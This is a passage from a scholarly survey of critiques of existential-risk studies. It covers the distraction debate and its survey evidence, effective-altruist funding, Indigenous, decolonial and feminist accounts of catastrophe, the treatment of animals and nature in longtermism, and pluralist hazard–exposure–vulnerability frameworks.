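| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
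| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI's capacity for immediate harm. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

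Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines push other worries out of people's minds. They studied neither years of such coverage nor institutions. Survey respondents can raise their ratings of two worries at once, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

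Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions and judged the distraction argument largely unsupported. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They also pointed out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That evidence is already dated, since the governor signed a different law on catastrophic AI risk a year later. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But California now has laws of both kinds, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction argument.

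Critics also question whose present harms get attention. A committee of Britain's House of Lords wanted policymakers to concentrate on the near term, and listed cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of doom nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do to the global South. One of its authors had earlier accused rich countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A government could therefore drop extinction from its agenda and still overlook people in Kenya, where organised misinformation was a problem even before chatbots.

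### Where the money goes

Effective altruists never abandoned global poverty, at least in their spending. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, estimated that the movement spent about $416 million in 2019, with 44% going to global health and 13% to farm animals. AI and biosecurity received about 10% each and other catastrophic risks 3%, so a little under a quarter went to the dangers that existential-risk researchers study.

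Those figures describe the movement shortly before Torres's essays, so they exclude the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran in 2022. The fund committed more than $100 million, mostly to long-term causes, in the months before its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

The roughly $40 million spent on AI risk in 2019 was a small share of funding, but it could have saved about 10,000 lives at Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what it costs to save a life with bednets. A donor can't spend the same dollar twice, so defenders can't answer this objection by saying that attention is unlimited. They have to argue that the money reduced the danger enough to be worth those lives. That argument doesn't have to count trillions of future people. Some cost-benefit arguments count only people alive today, and Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*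 bases its concern about AI mostly on the size of the risk.

The complaint that existential-risk work diverts money from the poor is much weaker for public money. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, roughly 500 times what effective altruists spent on all causes in 2019. Ord noted in *The Precipice* that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, so redirecting its budget to aid would not noticeably help the poor.

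The largest recent cut to aid came in early 2025, when the American government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in a cost-cutting drive led by Musk. Critics may see a connection to longtermism, because Musk had called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". But his stated reasons for the cuts were waste and fraud, and many longtermists give to the kind of health programme that lost its funding.

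Defenders also say that the poor have most to gain from preventing global catastrophes, because such disasters usually hit them hardest. The World Bank estimates that Covid pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. This is a strong reason to prevent pandemics and wars, but it applies just as much to disasters from which humanity would recover, so it gives no reason to treat extinction differently from other disasters.

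Many measures reduce both present harms and existential risks. Better disease surveillance helps against cholera as well as engineered viruses, and food reserves help in a bad harvest as well as a nuclear winter. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harm today's AI systems do to society and politics could make other existential risks worse. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap has limits. Removing racist and abusive text from a model's training data helps the people it would have insulted, but someone who fears that a superintelligence will escape human control may think this does nothing to prevent that.

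## Indigenous, decolonial and feminist accounts of the end of the world

Some critics of existential-risk studies begin with catastrophes that have already happened. They argue that European conquest ended the worlds of many Indigenous peoples, and that researchers overlook this when they look for the end of the world only in the future. Several call their approach decolonial, meaning that they want to rid today's ideas and institutions of assumptions left over from colonial rule. Feminist critics start from the work of bearing, raising and caring for people, on which every possible future depends.

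Much of this criticism comes from writing on climate change, geology or nuclear strategy, and others have since applied it to existential-risk studies.

### The population collapse after 1492

The largest known case is the Americas after 1492. Nobody counted the population before the Europeans came, and epidemics often travelled ahead of them, so historians estimate it from tribute lists, baptisms, reports of army sizes and the remains of houses. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines 119 published regional estimates into a total of 60.5 million people in 1492, with the middle half of the possible totals lying between 44.8 and 78.2 million. It estimates that the population fell by 90% over the next century, to about six million.

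Scholars still dispute the starting figure. One often-quoted estimate is about 40 million, and another estimate is 112 million. Koch and colleagues used every estimate they found without judging its quality, so their range mostly reflects how far scholars disagree.

*European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), a World Economic Forum article by the researchers behind the estimate, puts the death toll of colonisation at 56 million, or about 10% of everyone then alive. That reaches the threshold some researchers use for a global catastrophe, although the deaths occurred over about a century. It was not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity as a whole recovered. His list of "mere ripples" includes smallpox but not the conquest that carried it to the Americas.

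Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to diseases new to the Americas, and say war, slavery and hunger made the losses worse. Some historians think this emphasis on immunity understates the conquerors' responsibility. Forced labour and the destruction of farming left people less able to survive an infection, or to have children afterwards. If these historians are right, policy partly caused the collapse, and comparing it to a natural pandemic is misleading.

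### Whyte on dystopia and crisis

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte thinks that many warnings about climate change describe as a dreadful future what Indigenous peoples have already been through. His examples in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* are ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crashes, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, some 1,000 miles south according to Whyte's *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019). They had to adapt at once to a different climate and different plants and animals. When a people can no longer reach a plant they depended on, the effect on them is much the same as if it had gone extinct.

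Whyte thinks the ancestors of today's Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, would have seen the present as a dystopia that left their societies with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". These ancestors changed their political institutions with the seasons, and women held positions of leadership. Their descendants live under a state that tried to end this system, and most of that state's citizens have never heard of the Anishinaabe.

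The phrase resembles "permanently and drastically curtail" in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. But an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, while Whyte writes about peoples who are still rebuilding. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross: "Indians survived the apocalypse."

In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2021), Whyte argues that colonisers have often defended their actions as a necessary response to a crisis. He uses "crisis epistemology" for a way of understanding the world in which the present seems unprecedented and urgent. Injustice can then seem necessary, because an unprecedented danger seems to leave little to learn from people who lived through earlier ones, and an urgent danger seems to leave no time to ask for anyone's consent.

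The removal of the Bikini islanders fits this description. In 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them the tests were for the good of mankind and would end all world wars. They went hungry on the island where the navy resettled them, and contamination has kept their community from returning to live on Bikini.

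Whyte prefers what he calls an epistemology of coordination, in which people prepare for constant change by maintaining bonds of kinship and responsibility. These bonds take time to build, so a government that first approaches a people in an emergency has probably waited too long.

Whyte's argument is consistent with a particular danger being both new and urgent, as an engineered virus could be. But people have long been tempted to make others bear the burden of stopping a danger, and there is plenty of that history to learn from.

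### Whose humanity and whose world?

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth. In *A Billion Black Anthropocenes or None* (2018), the geographer Kathryn Yusoff objects to the idea that "humanity" caused this epoch and now faces its dangers together. Colonial mines and plantations depended on enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, like gold and land. Yusoff argues that geology helped justify this by classifying the world as resources to extract. Empires inflicted environmental harm on black and Indigenous people for centuries before it alarmed the people who had benefited.

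Yusoff criticizes geology, but her argument also applies to existential-risk researchers who speak for humanity as a whole. Crary complains that these researchers hide who created the danger. Yusoff goes further, arguing that Europeans built the category "human" by leaving other people out of it. Her argument is a good reason to check who is included when somebody speaks of humanity's interests, but it doesn't justify abandoning the category, since people have also used the idea of a common humanity to oppose slavery.

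The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro compare Western stories about the end of the world with Amazonian ones. In the Western stories, either the world goes on without people or people go on without a world, as in the hope of uploading minds to machines. According to *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World* (Peterson, 2018), a review of their book, they argue that both versions assume humans act and nature is passive.

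*Is There Any World to Come?* (Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, 2015) recounts a story told by the Aikewara of the Amazon, in which the world at first contained only people and tortoises. In many Amazonian stories, some of the first people turned into the animals, plants, rivers and stars, and those who did not change became today's humans. In this view, other species therefore have societies of their own, and what Westerners call the environment is a "society of societies". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro present this as the reverse of the technological singularity, in which animals that became human go on to become machines.

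The French philosopher Bruno Latour had doubted that small "traditional" peoples could extend their ways of life to enormous modern cities. In *Há mundo por vir?*, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro reply that people in rich countries may soon have to live on a smaller scale themselves. They argue that after a catastrophe, small populations and simple technology could be an advantage, and Indigenous peoples' experience could become a crucial "resource". They add that the world has about 370 million Indigenous people, more than the combined population of the United States and Canada when they wrote.

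They call people who are bound to the Earth "Terrans" and oppose them to modern "Humans". Peterson doubts that this new division is a good way to overcome the old one between humans and nature. In *Anthropocene dreams*, Bacevic complains that the book presents Indigenous peoples as last-minute saviours of the world and not as actors in their own right.

### Hanson's refuge

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticise the field more directly in "Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'" (2020). They argue that much writing about the end of the world consists of "white apocalyptic visions", in which writers treat the fall of institutions that have mostly benefited white people as the end of the world for everyone, and then plan how to rebuild those institutions. Mitchell and Chaudhury prefer the futures imagined by black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour, who are often less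 attached to the present order.

Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples include a chapter by the economist Robin Hanson in the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Hanson suggested that underground refuges might prevent extinction. Because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, he proposed that the occupants should include "real hunter-gatherers" and people who already lived by small-scale farming. Mitchell and Chaudhury concluded that he was "quite literally" proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour to bring about the "re-generation of whiteness".

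In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire these people with their consent and did not much care about anyone's race. He also asks how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. Mitchell and Chaudhury could answer that by whiteness they mean a social order rather than a skin colour, and that his survivors' descendants would eventually return to industry.

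Nothing in the passage supports the accusation of slavery. A fair but much smaller criticism is that the passage treats hunter-gatherers as people at an early stage of a path to industrial society and considers their skills only for their use to everyone else. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro also see Indigenous ways of life as useful after a catastrophe, but they want rich societies to learn from them, while Hanson wanted a route back to industry.

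*Apocalypse from below* (2024) places Mitchell and Chaudhury among environmental thinkers who fear that apocalyptic ideas lead to authoritarian and discriminatory policies. It notes that other political theorists have recently defended such ideas, so critics of existential-risk studies need not reject all talk of the end of the world.

### *Calamity Theory* and the dung beetles

Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* focuses on the field's founding model, chiefly as Bostrom and Ord developed it. They object that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" without saying clearly what intelligence is. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, they argue that emotional, artistic and social intelligence matter just as much. They also find it odd that superintelligence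 is both the worst danger and the goal. Bostrom would probably see no contradiction, because he wants superintelligence only once people can make it safe.

Schuster and Woods's main historical objection is that the field's founders judge the importance of real events by comparing them with an imagined future one. Compared with the loss of the whole future, colonial genocide and the famines of the British Empire look like small interruptions. Schuster and Woods also find very little discussion of consent in the field. They recall a lecture on triggering volcanic eruptions to cool the planet, in which the speaker never mentioned consulting the people who live near the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous. They accept that the field is changing and that many of its researchers now do ordinary policy work on future threats.

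The book's best-known passage concerns a comparison from Bostrom's 2013 paper. To show that scholars neglect human extinction, Bostrom had searched the academic database Scopus and found 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Schuster and Woods searched Scopus again in March 2020, also looking up "genocide", and then tried another database, JSTOR.

| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
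|---|---|---|
| "human extinction" | Slightly more than Bostrom found | 66,809 |
| "genocide" | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| "extinction" | | 134,089 |

The two databases give such different results that neither is a good measure of how much scholars care about a subject. The JSTOR figure for human extinction probably includes many articles that merely contain both words, such as articles on humans driving birds to extinction. Schuster and Woods also found much research on nuclear war and engineered bioweapons, which a search for the phrase "human extinction" would mostly miss. Bostrom's comparison therefore made the whole subject look more neglected than it was.

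The 7,166 papers on genocide show that Bostrom overlooked a large body of research on how mass killing begins and how outsiders might prevent it, but they do not refute him. Genocide scholars study how some people destroy others, and rarely ask what would be lost if nobody survived. Genocides also still happen, so the size of the literature does not prove that the problem gets enough attention.

### Feminist arguments

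Few feminist writers have criticised existential-risk studies directly, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on economics, care and war.

The first argument is about birth. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth would require roughly as many pregnancies, unless technology replaces them, and then years of childcare. Women have done most of this work. In *If Women Counted* (1988), the New Zealand economist and former politician Marilyn Waring criticised national accounts for leaving it out. In *The Economization of Life* (2017), the historian Michelle Murphy described how cold-war economists calculated the financial benefit of preventing births in poor countries, and how these calculations supported birth-control programmes there. A total utilitarian instead counts every extra happy life as a gain, but this calculation also leaves out the woman who would have to carry the child.

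The founding argument for existential-risk studies is for preventing extinction, not for having more children. MacAskill, who thinks having children can be good for the world, explicitly opposes restricting contraception or abortion. But someone who counts extra lives as a benefit needs another principle, such as a right to control one's own body, to explain why that benefit doesn't justify pressuring women to have children.

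A second argument is about whose work keeps people alive. Women make up about 70% of the world's health and care workers, and during Covid many had to risk infection to do their jobs. In 1990 the political theorists Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto defined care as "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'". By that definition, most existential-risk reduction is care. A plan for a refuge that covers food, air and the number of occupants is incomplete, even as engineering, if it leaves out who would nurse the sick or look after the babies.

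The third argument is that the field prefers mastery to care. The philosopher Val Plumwood argued in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993) that Western thought ranks reason above nature, mind above body and men above women, and treats the higher of each pair as entitled to rule the lower. Technological maturity, which Bostrom defines partly by control over nature, is clearly open to this criticism. In 1999, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles similarly objected to the idea that a mind is information that could exist without its body. On The Good Robot, Woods called feminist work on embodiment "basically completely absent" from discussions of existential risk.

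Carol Cohn had stronger evidence, though about a different group, American nuclear strategists. She spent a year among them in the 1980s and described it in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). Their technical language described weapons and gave them almost no way to talk about the people the weapons would kill. As she learned the language, she found it harder to express her own concern for those people. Existential-risk researchers also use abstract language about mass death, but someone would have to observe them as closely to know whether it affects them the same way.

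Mastery and care can go together. A vaccine gives people control over a virus, and parents want it because they care about their children. The feminist criticism of mastery is more persuasive when researchers treat control as a good in itself, or forget the people whose daily work makes that control useful.

### A people's destruction and the species' extinction

The destruction of a people differs from the extinction of humanity because other people remain after a genocide, and they can shelter survivors, punish the killers or help to revive a language. Researchers can reasonably use separate terms for the two without implying that genocide matters little.

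The critics can accept all this, because their point is about what researchers notice. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, distinguishes extinction risk, existential risk and global catastrophic risk. The destruction of a single small people fits none of these categories. Humanity as a whole recovered after 1492, in that the world had more people in 1700 than in 1500, but the outcome was very different for the peoples of Hispaniola, where Columbus first settled.

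Existential-risk researchers have written about this history. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that invasion and disease together may have killed more than 90% of the people of the Americas. He gives 10% of the world's population as a rough upper bound for the deaths, which is close to the best estimate that Koch and colleagues had published the year before. He wanted to judge how deadly a pandemic can be, so he says little about conquest. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued that small forces under Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque gained power over much larger societies with only modest advantages in technology, and that an AI system might gain power over all of humanity in the same way.

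Colonial history also offers evidence of how populations recover. Demographers have studied 238 surviving Indigenous societies in Brazil, using censuses that in some cases go back more than a century. Where the censuses recorded a society's collapse, it had usually lost over 80% of its people around the time of sustained contact with outsiders. Yet most societies began to grow again within ten years, often by 3% to 4% a year, and a few recovered from fewer than ten people. The demographers also ran simulations, in which groups of two nearly always died out within a century and groups of more than 500 almost never did. These findings support the view that humanity could recover biologically from a very small number of survivors.

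The sample, however, leaves out the roughly three-quarters of Brazil's Indigenous societies that disappeared after colonisation began. Some survivors grew partly by merging with their neighbours, which the last people on Earth could not do. The simulations also assumed an average of 5.8 births per woman, so the feminist question about who would do the work of recovery applies here too. A society growing at 3% or 4% a year doubles in size in about twenty years, but it may still have lost its land, its language and the power to govern itself, the losses Whyte's ancestors would have noticed first.

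## The charge that only humans and their successors count

Ecological critics of existential-risk studies often conflate two charges that need different answers. One is that the field is human-centred and values other species only as means to human survival. The other is that it values posthuman or digital successors above both nature and the humans alive now. Someone who cared only about *Homo sapiens* would be human-centred but would still object to machines replacing people.

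### Who counts as "Earth-originating intelligent life"

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 definitions both use the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". It covers any intelligent beings that descend from people or that people build, wherever they live, but leaves out most of the living world. The 2013 paper explains that "humanity" means the same thing. Under these definitions, it would not be an existential catastrophe if people died out after handing over to conscious machines with excellent prospects. Permanent technological stagnation would be one, even if forests and oceans stayed healthy.

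The charge about successors and Torres's accusation of "pro-extinctionism" both come from this contrast. Cremer and Kemp complain that the founding definition "is not concerned with humans per se", and doubt that work on posthumans belongs in the study of existential risk. They would rather study the survival of *Homo sapiens*, because scientists can investigate an existing species and ask its members what future they want.

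But defining existential risk in terms of *Homo sapiens* alone, as these critics propose, would make the field more human-centred. Machines could no longer stand in for people, and whales and forests would still be left out. Bostrom's wording at least allows for another species, such as descendants of today's crows that became intelligent after humans had gone.

We can favour our own species without thinking it better than others. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons for prolonging the human species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Parents favour their own children on similar grounds. But people are also attached to elephants and coral reefs, so this defence gives no reason to care only about humans.

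### Species loss as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguished existential risks from risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. He gave environmental collapse as an example of a risk factor. He also estimated about a one-in-a-thousand chance that environmental damage other than climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

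In discussing bees, for example, he cited a review which found that losing every pollinator would cut world crop production by 3% to 8%. He called that prospect an environmental tragedy and a crisis for humanity, but saw no reason to think it was an existential risk.

This is a sensible answer to whether people would survive, but ecological critics think that is the wrong question. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species face extinction. If they all disappeared and harvests held up, there would be very little existential loss by Ord's method. In *Greening the Universe* (2022), Owe, an environmental philosopher who works on global catastrophic risk, defines such risks by their effects on the whole "Earth-life-system". Under that definition, a mass extinction is a catastrophe regardless of what happens to harvests.

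Ord can reply that having a category for threats to humanity's future does not imply that nothing else matters, just as having a cancer charity does not imply that heart disease is harmless. This is a fair defense of the category, but it works less well when the category is used to set priorities, as it is under maxipok, because whatever the definition leaves out then gets lower priority.

Critics similarly complain that plans for space settlement treat nature as raw material. Bostrom counted unused starlight as waste in a 2003 paper, and Cremer and Kemp say that his later definition demands "the full exploitation of available matter". In *Superintelligence*, he considered turning almost all of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) recounts that he would have kept the Milky Way for humans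 and other life from Earth.

Some environmental philosophers object even to altering lifeless planets, because they value natural processes for their own sake. Baum and Owe are sceptical, since they find it almost unthinkable that making the Earth lifeless could be good, and so making dead planets Earth-like seems clearly good to them. But someone could still value both a living Earth and an untouched Mars.

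Owe wants humanity to go into space for ecological reasons. The warming sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so its ecosystems can last only if a technological species carries them elsewhere, either to suitable planets or to habitats built from scratch. Ord similarly argued in *The Precipice* that even if most of the value on Earth lies in the rest of nature, humans may be the only ones who can save it from the sun. This gives ecologists a strong reason to want humanity to survive, though it doesn't help the species that will disappear this century.

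### The last man

The philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) gave the classic argument for value without humans in 1973. He imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who sets about killing "every living thing, animal or plant", as far as he can. Routley thought this is wrong, even if the man kills painlessly and no people will live after him.

Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, works out exactly what the example proves. Routley was attacking a principle that he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do what they like as long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. His argument has three steps:

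1. The principle permits what the last man does, because there is nobody else to harm and he does not harm himself.
2. What he does is wrong.
3. Therefore the principle is false.

The argument is valid if "others" means other people, or if painless killing does not count as harm. But Lamb points out that its conclusion leaves open why the act is wrong. It does not establish that trees have value in themselves, let alone rights, which Routley did not think an environmental ethic required. It does rule out the explanation that people will miss the forest. The ecological view requires the further premise that the wrong is best explained by living things having value apart from their use to anyone.

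The simplest way for a defender of a human-centred or utilitarian ethics to resist is to deny the second step. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. In 1903 G. E. Moore answered him by imagining two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1912 Moore had changed his mind and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. An intuition that Moore could lose in nine years is a weak basis for an ethics, although many people still share Routley's reaction.

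Even if we blame the man's character instead, the vice seems to depend on the forest being worth something. One could say that wanton destruction is vicious whatever its object, but hardly anyone would think him vicious if he spent his last hours tearing up blank paper.

A third defence is that "valuable" means valuable to humans. Routley and Routley reply in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition of a word people already use can be mistaken, and that people do not ordinarily restrict "valuable" in this way.

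The most important reply here is that the man wrongs the animals. Even a painless death deprives a deer of the rest of its life. He may also prevent another intelligent species from evolving, which would count as a loss under Bostrom's definition. In the table, what the man destroys varies, and no intelligent species could evolve in time, which removes this last complication.

| What he destroys | Only humans matter | Only experiences matter; wild lives are good overall | Only experiences matter; wild lives are bad overall | Species and ecosystems matter in themselves |
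|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals and plants, painlessly | No loss | Loss | Gain | Loss |
| A forest with no sentient animals in it | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| A rare bird species, which he replaces with as many equally well-off birds of a common kind | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss |

Routley's original case therefore cannot be used to choose between caring about animals and caring about ecosystems, since people with either view may condemn the last man. The two views differ on the empty forest and the rare bird, but intuitions about those cases are probably weaker.

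The example also shows how little Bostrom's definition covers. If no intelligent life can follow the last man, the existential catastrophe is already complete when he starts destroying the forest, so the destruction cannot add to it. A defender of the definition can call the destruction a separate evil, but would then have to say how much weight it deserves against existential risk.

### Animals in the longtermist calculation

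Utilitarians reject species membership as a criterion for moral concern. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters is whether a creature can suffer, and Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the principle famous. O'Brien (2024) argues that the basic case for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to humans. *Animals and Longtermism* describes views that include all sentient beings as "equally longtermist".

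Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, report that there are roughly 10¹⁰ people, 10¹¹ land vertebrates and 10¹⁵ vertebrates in the oceans. Even if the welfare of one person counted for as much as that of ten thousand fish, the fish would together count for ten times as much as all of humanity.

Longtermists have mostly ignored animals. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* discusses them in one subsection of one chapter. The philosopher Christian Tarsney left them out of his calculations, arguing that nobody knows whether longtermist projects help or harm animals, and that including them would probably change the results by no more than a factor of ten to a hundred. Browning and Veit reject both claims. Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, found that AI ethics also gives nonhumans limited and inconsistent attention,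 and that most of this attention goes to the moral status of AI itself.

The charge of human-centredness fits what many longtermists write about better than it fits their principles. The charge about successors does follow from those principles. If a being's species does not matter morally, it is hard to see why being made of flesh should. Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds would outnumber today's fish by a factor of 10²³. Browning and Veit admit that they have no simple reply if humans spread through space without other animals. They suggest that settlers might take farm animals with them or create ecosystems that soon fill with wild animals.

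Tarsney's first claim is also more troubling for the founding case than he suggested. Farmers kill about 70 billion chickens a year, nearly nine for every person alive. If future people farmed animals at the same rate and in the same conditions, each additional happy human life could bring more suffering than happiness into the world, and a utilitarian could not assume that preventing human extinction was good. *Optimistic longtermism is terrible for animals* warns that MacAskill's optimism "could be disastrous" for animals. Longtermists can hope that people will give up factory farming and add that only humans are likely ever to help animals in the wild, but neither is certain.

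### When fewer wild animals might be better

A female cod can lay several million eggs a year. In a stable population, about two of her offspring survive to breed, and the rest starve, fall ill or get eaten, usually very young. Many other animals reproduce similarly. If their young can suffer, most wild lives may be short and bad.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill reported that human activity had probably reduced animal populations over the previous forty years, though he called the evidence limited and conflicting. He then wrote that if wild animals' lives are worse than nothing on average, which he thought "plausible (though uncertain)", then from the animals' own perspective "the enormous growth and expansion of *Homo sapiens* has been a good thing". He called this conclusion "dizzying". Critics who say he simply welcomed the decline leave out the condition. He told the economist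 Tyler Cowen in an interview that he would be wary of "just paving over the jungle" on such weak evidence.

*Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, a less cautious blog post, holds that policies resulting in fewer wild animals are generally better. Most ecologists see this as a reason to reject the whole way of thinking, because it implies that destroying a rainforest is a benefit, and a greater one the more life the forest supported.

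Browning and Veit doubt that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild. Where suffering does outweigh happiness, they would rather improve the animals' lives than destroy their habitat, since this removes the suffering and adds something good. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, might make animals suffer less. This is more humane than what MacAskill's critics feared, but it would involve remaking wild nature. Browning and Veit see no obvious link between being natural and being good, because pain and extinction are natural too. They also accept that if dogs could enjoy life as much as people and were easier to satisfy, there would be a reason to favour more dogs over more humans.

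A mass extinction need not count as a loss in this kind of calculation. Browning and Veit point out that it would reduce the number of species but not necessarily the number of animals. Pests that do well in cities would multiply, and a warmer climate could let insects spread towards the poles.

### A species or its members

In the 1970s and 1980s the United States Navy removed tens of thousands of feral goats from San Clemente Island, off California, because they were eating rare native plants. The Navy had many of them shot, and an animal-protection group sued to stop the shooting. Unlike the goats, the plants presumably could not suffer. Someone who thinks a species matters in itself can side with the plants directly, but someone who thinks only experiences matter needs an indirect reason, such as the pleasure the plants give people or the needs of other animals that depend on them.

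In surveys, the public seems to reject the purely human-centred view. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) cites a study in which only 4% of Swedish adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, while about half valued it equally with human welfare. In another, 81% of Americans said that wildlife has intrinsic value. If existential-risk researchers are to represent what people care about, as Cremer and Kemp want, they can hardly consider only humans. But we can't tell from these surveys what to do about the goats, because a person who values wildlife may be thinking of individual animals or of species.

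Owe values both, giving the highest value to the living system as a whole and some value to the well-being of each creature in it. These values can conflict sharply, as Owe's hope of "greening the universe" shows. An ecologist might consider a galaxy full of Earth-like worlds the best possible future, but a utilitarian who thinks wild lives are mostly bad would prefer a lifeless galaxy, because all those living worlds would multiply suffering on an astronomical scale. Owe lists minimising suffering among the challenges of such a project.

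Baum and Owe propose a compromise in which people preserve the Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and use the rest of the accessible universe to create as much value as they can. Even preserving the whole Milky Way would take very little from people who want to maximise value, because it is one of at least a hundred billion galaxies. They call the case for this compromise strong but not definitive, and they leave open how to manage the preserved area. Wild animals there might go on starving and eating one another. Many ecologists accept this as part of a living system, but some utilitarians would want to end it as soon as they knew how.

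## Pluralists who study interacting and slow-building risks

Most of the critics discussed so far object to the values behind existential-risk studies. Pluralists share some of that concern, but they object at least as much to the field's methods. They want the field to draw on many disciplines and value systems, with none dominant. Many of them work in the field, especially at the Cambridge centre, and they agree that scholars should study how humanity might die out. But they think the founders concentrated on single events that could kill everyone, and so neglected disasters that build up slowly or arise when several smaller problems combine.

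### The four parts of a risk

Bostrom and Ord organised much of their work as lists of dangers, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes would call these hazards, and they treat a hazard as only one part of a risk. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, distinguish four parts:

- **Hazard:** the event or process that could do harm.
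- **Exposure:** the people and things in its way.
- **Vulnerability:** the weaknesses that allow it to harm them.
- **Response:** what people do about it, which may help or make matters worse.

Nathaniel Cooke, who introduced these ideas to effective altruists, uses a shooting as an example. The bullet is the hazard, being in its path is the exposure, and the body's need for blood and working organs is the vulnerability. The response might be first aid, or a bystander's disastrous attempt to dig the bullet out.

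Some researchers write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Cooke warns against putting numbers into such formulas, but the multiplication shows that reducing any one factor reduces the whole risk. For example, a country that can't stop a drought can make itself less vulnerable by storing grain. Responses can also add to the risk. A government that bans food exports during a shortage may push up prices everywhere else, and one that takes emergency powers may create a new danger.

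### Boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this analysis to existential risk. They agreed with Bostrom about which outcomes to avoid, but argued that he and others had studied too few of the ways those outcomes could come about. A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse with many causes, none of which looks like an existential risk by itself. The paper sorted humanity's vulnerabilities by how they arise.

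| Source of the vulnerability | Example |
|---|---|
| Human existence itself | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Omission | Nobody has built a food supply that could withstand a volcanic winter |
| Negligence | Farmers worldwide grow the same few staple crops, so one disease could destroy much of the harvest |
| Intention | Nuclear states keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false |

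The last example is intentional because deterrence depends on some chance that the weapons will go off. A state that keeps its missiles ready accepts a higher risk of accidental war to make its threat more believable. Better sensors would reduce that risk, but removing it would require changing military policy. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical measure, such as building more vaccine factories, could give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

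They concede that vulnerability hardly matters for some hazards. If a physics experiment could destroy the planet, the only useful policy would be to prevent the experiment. A bigger problem is that their classification includes so much. Their examples run from computer chips to the way people greet each other, and the classification gives a government no way to decide which to deal with first.

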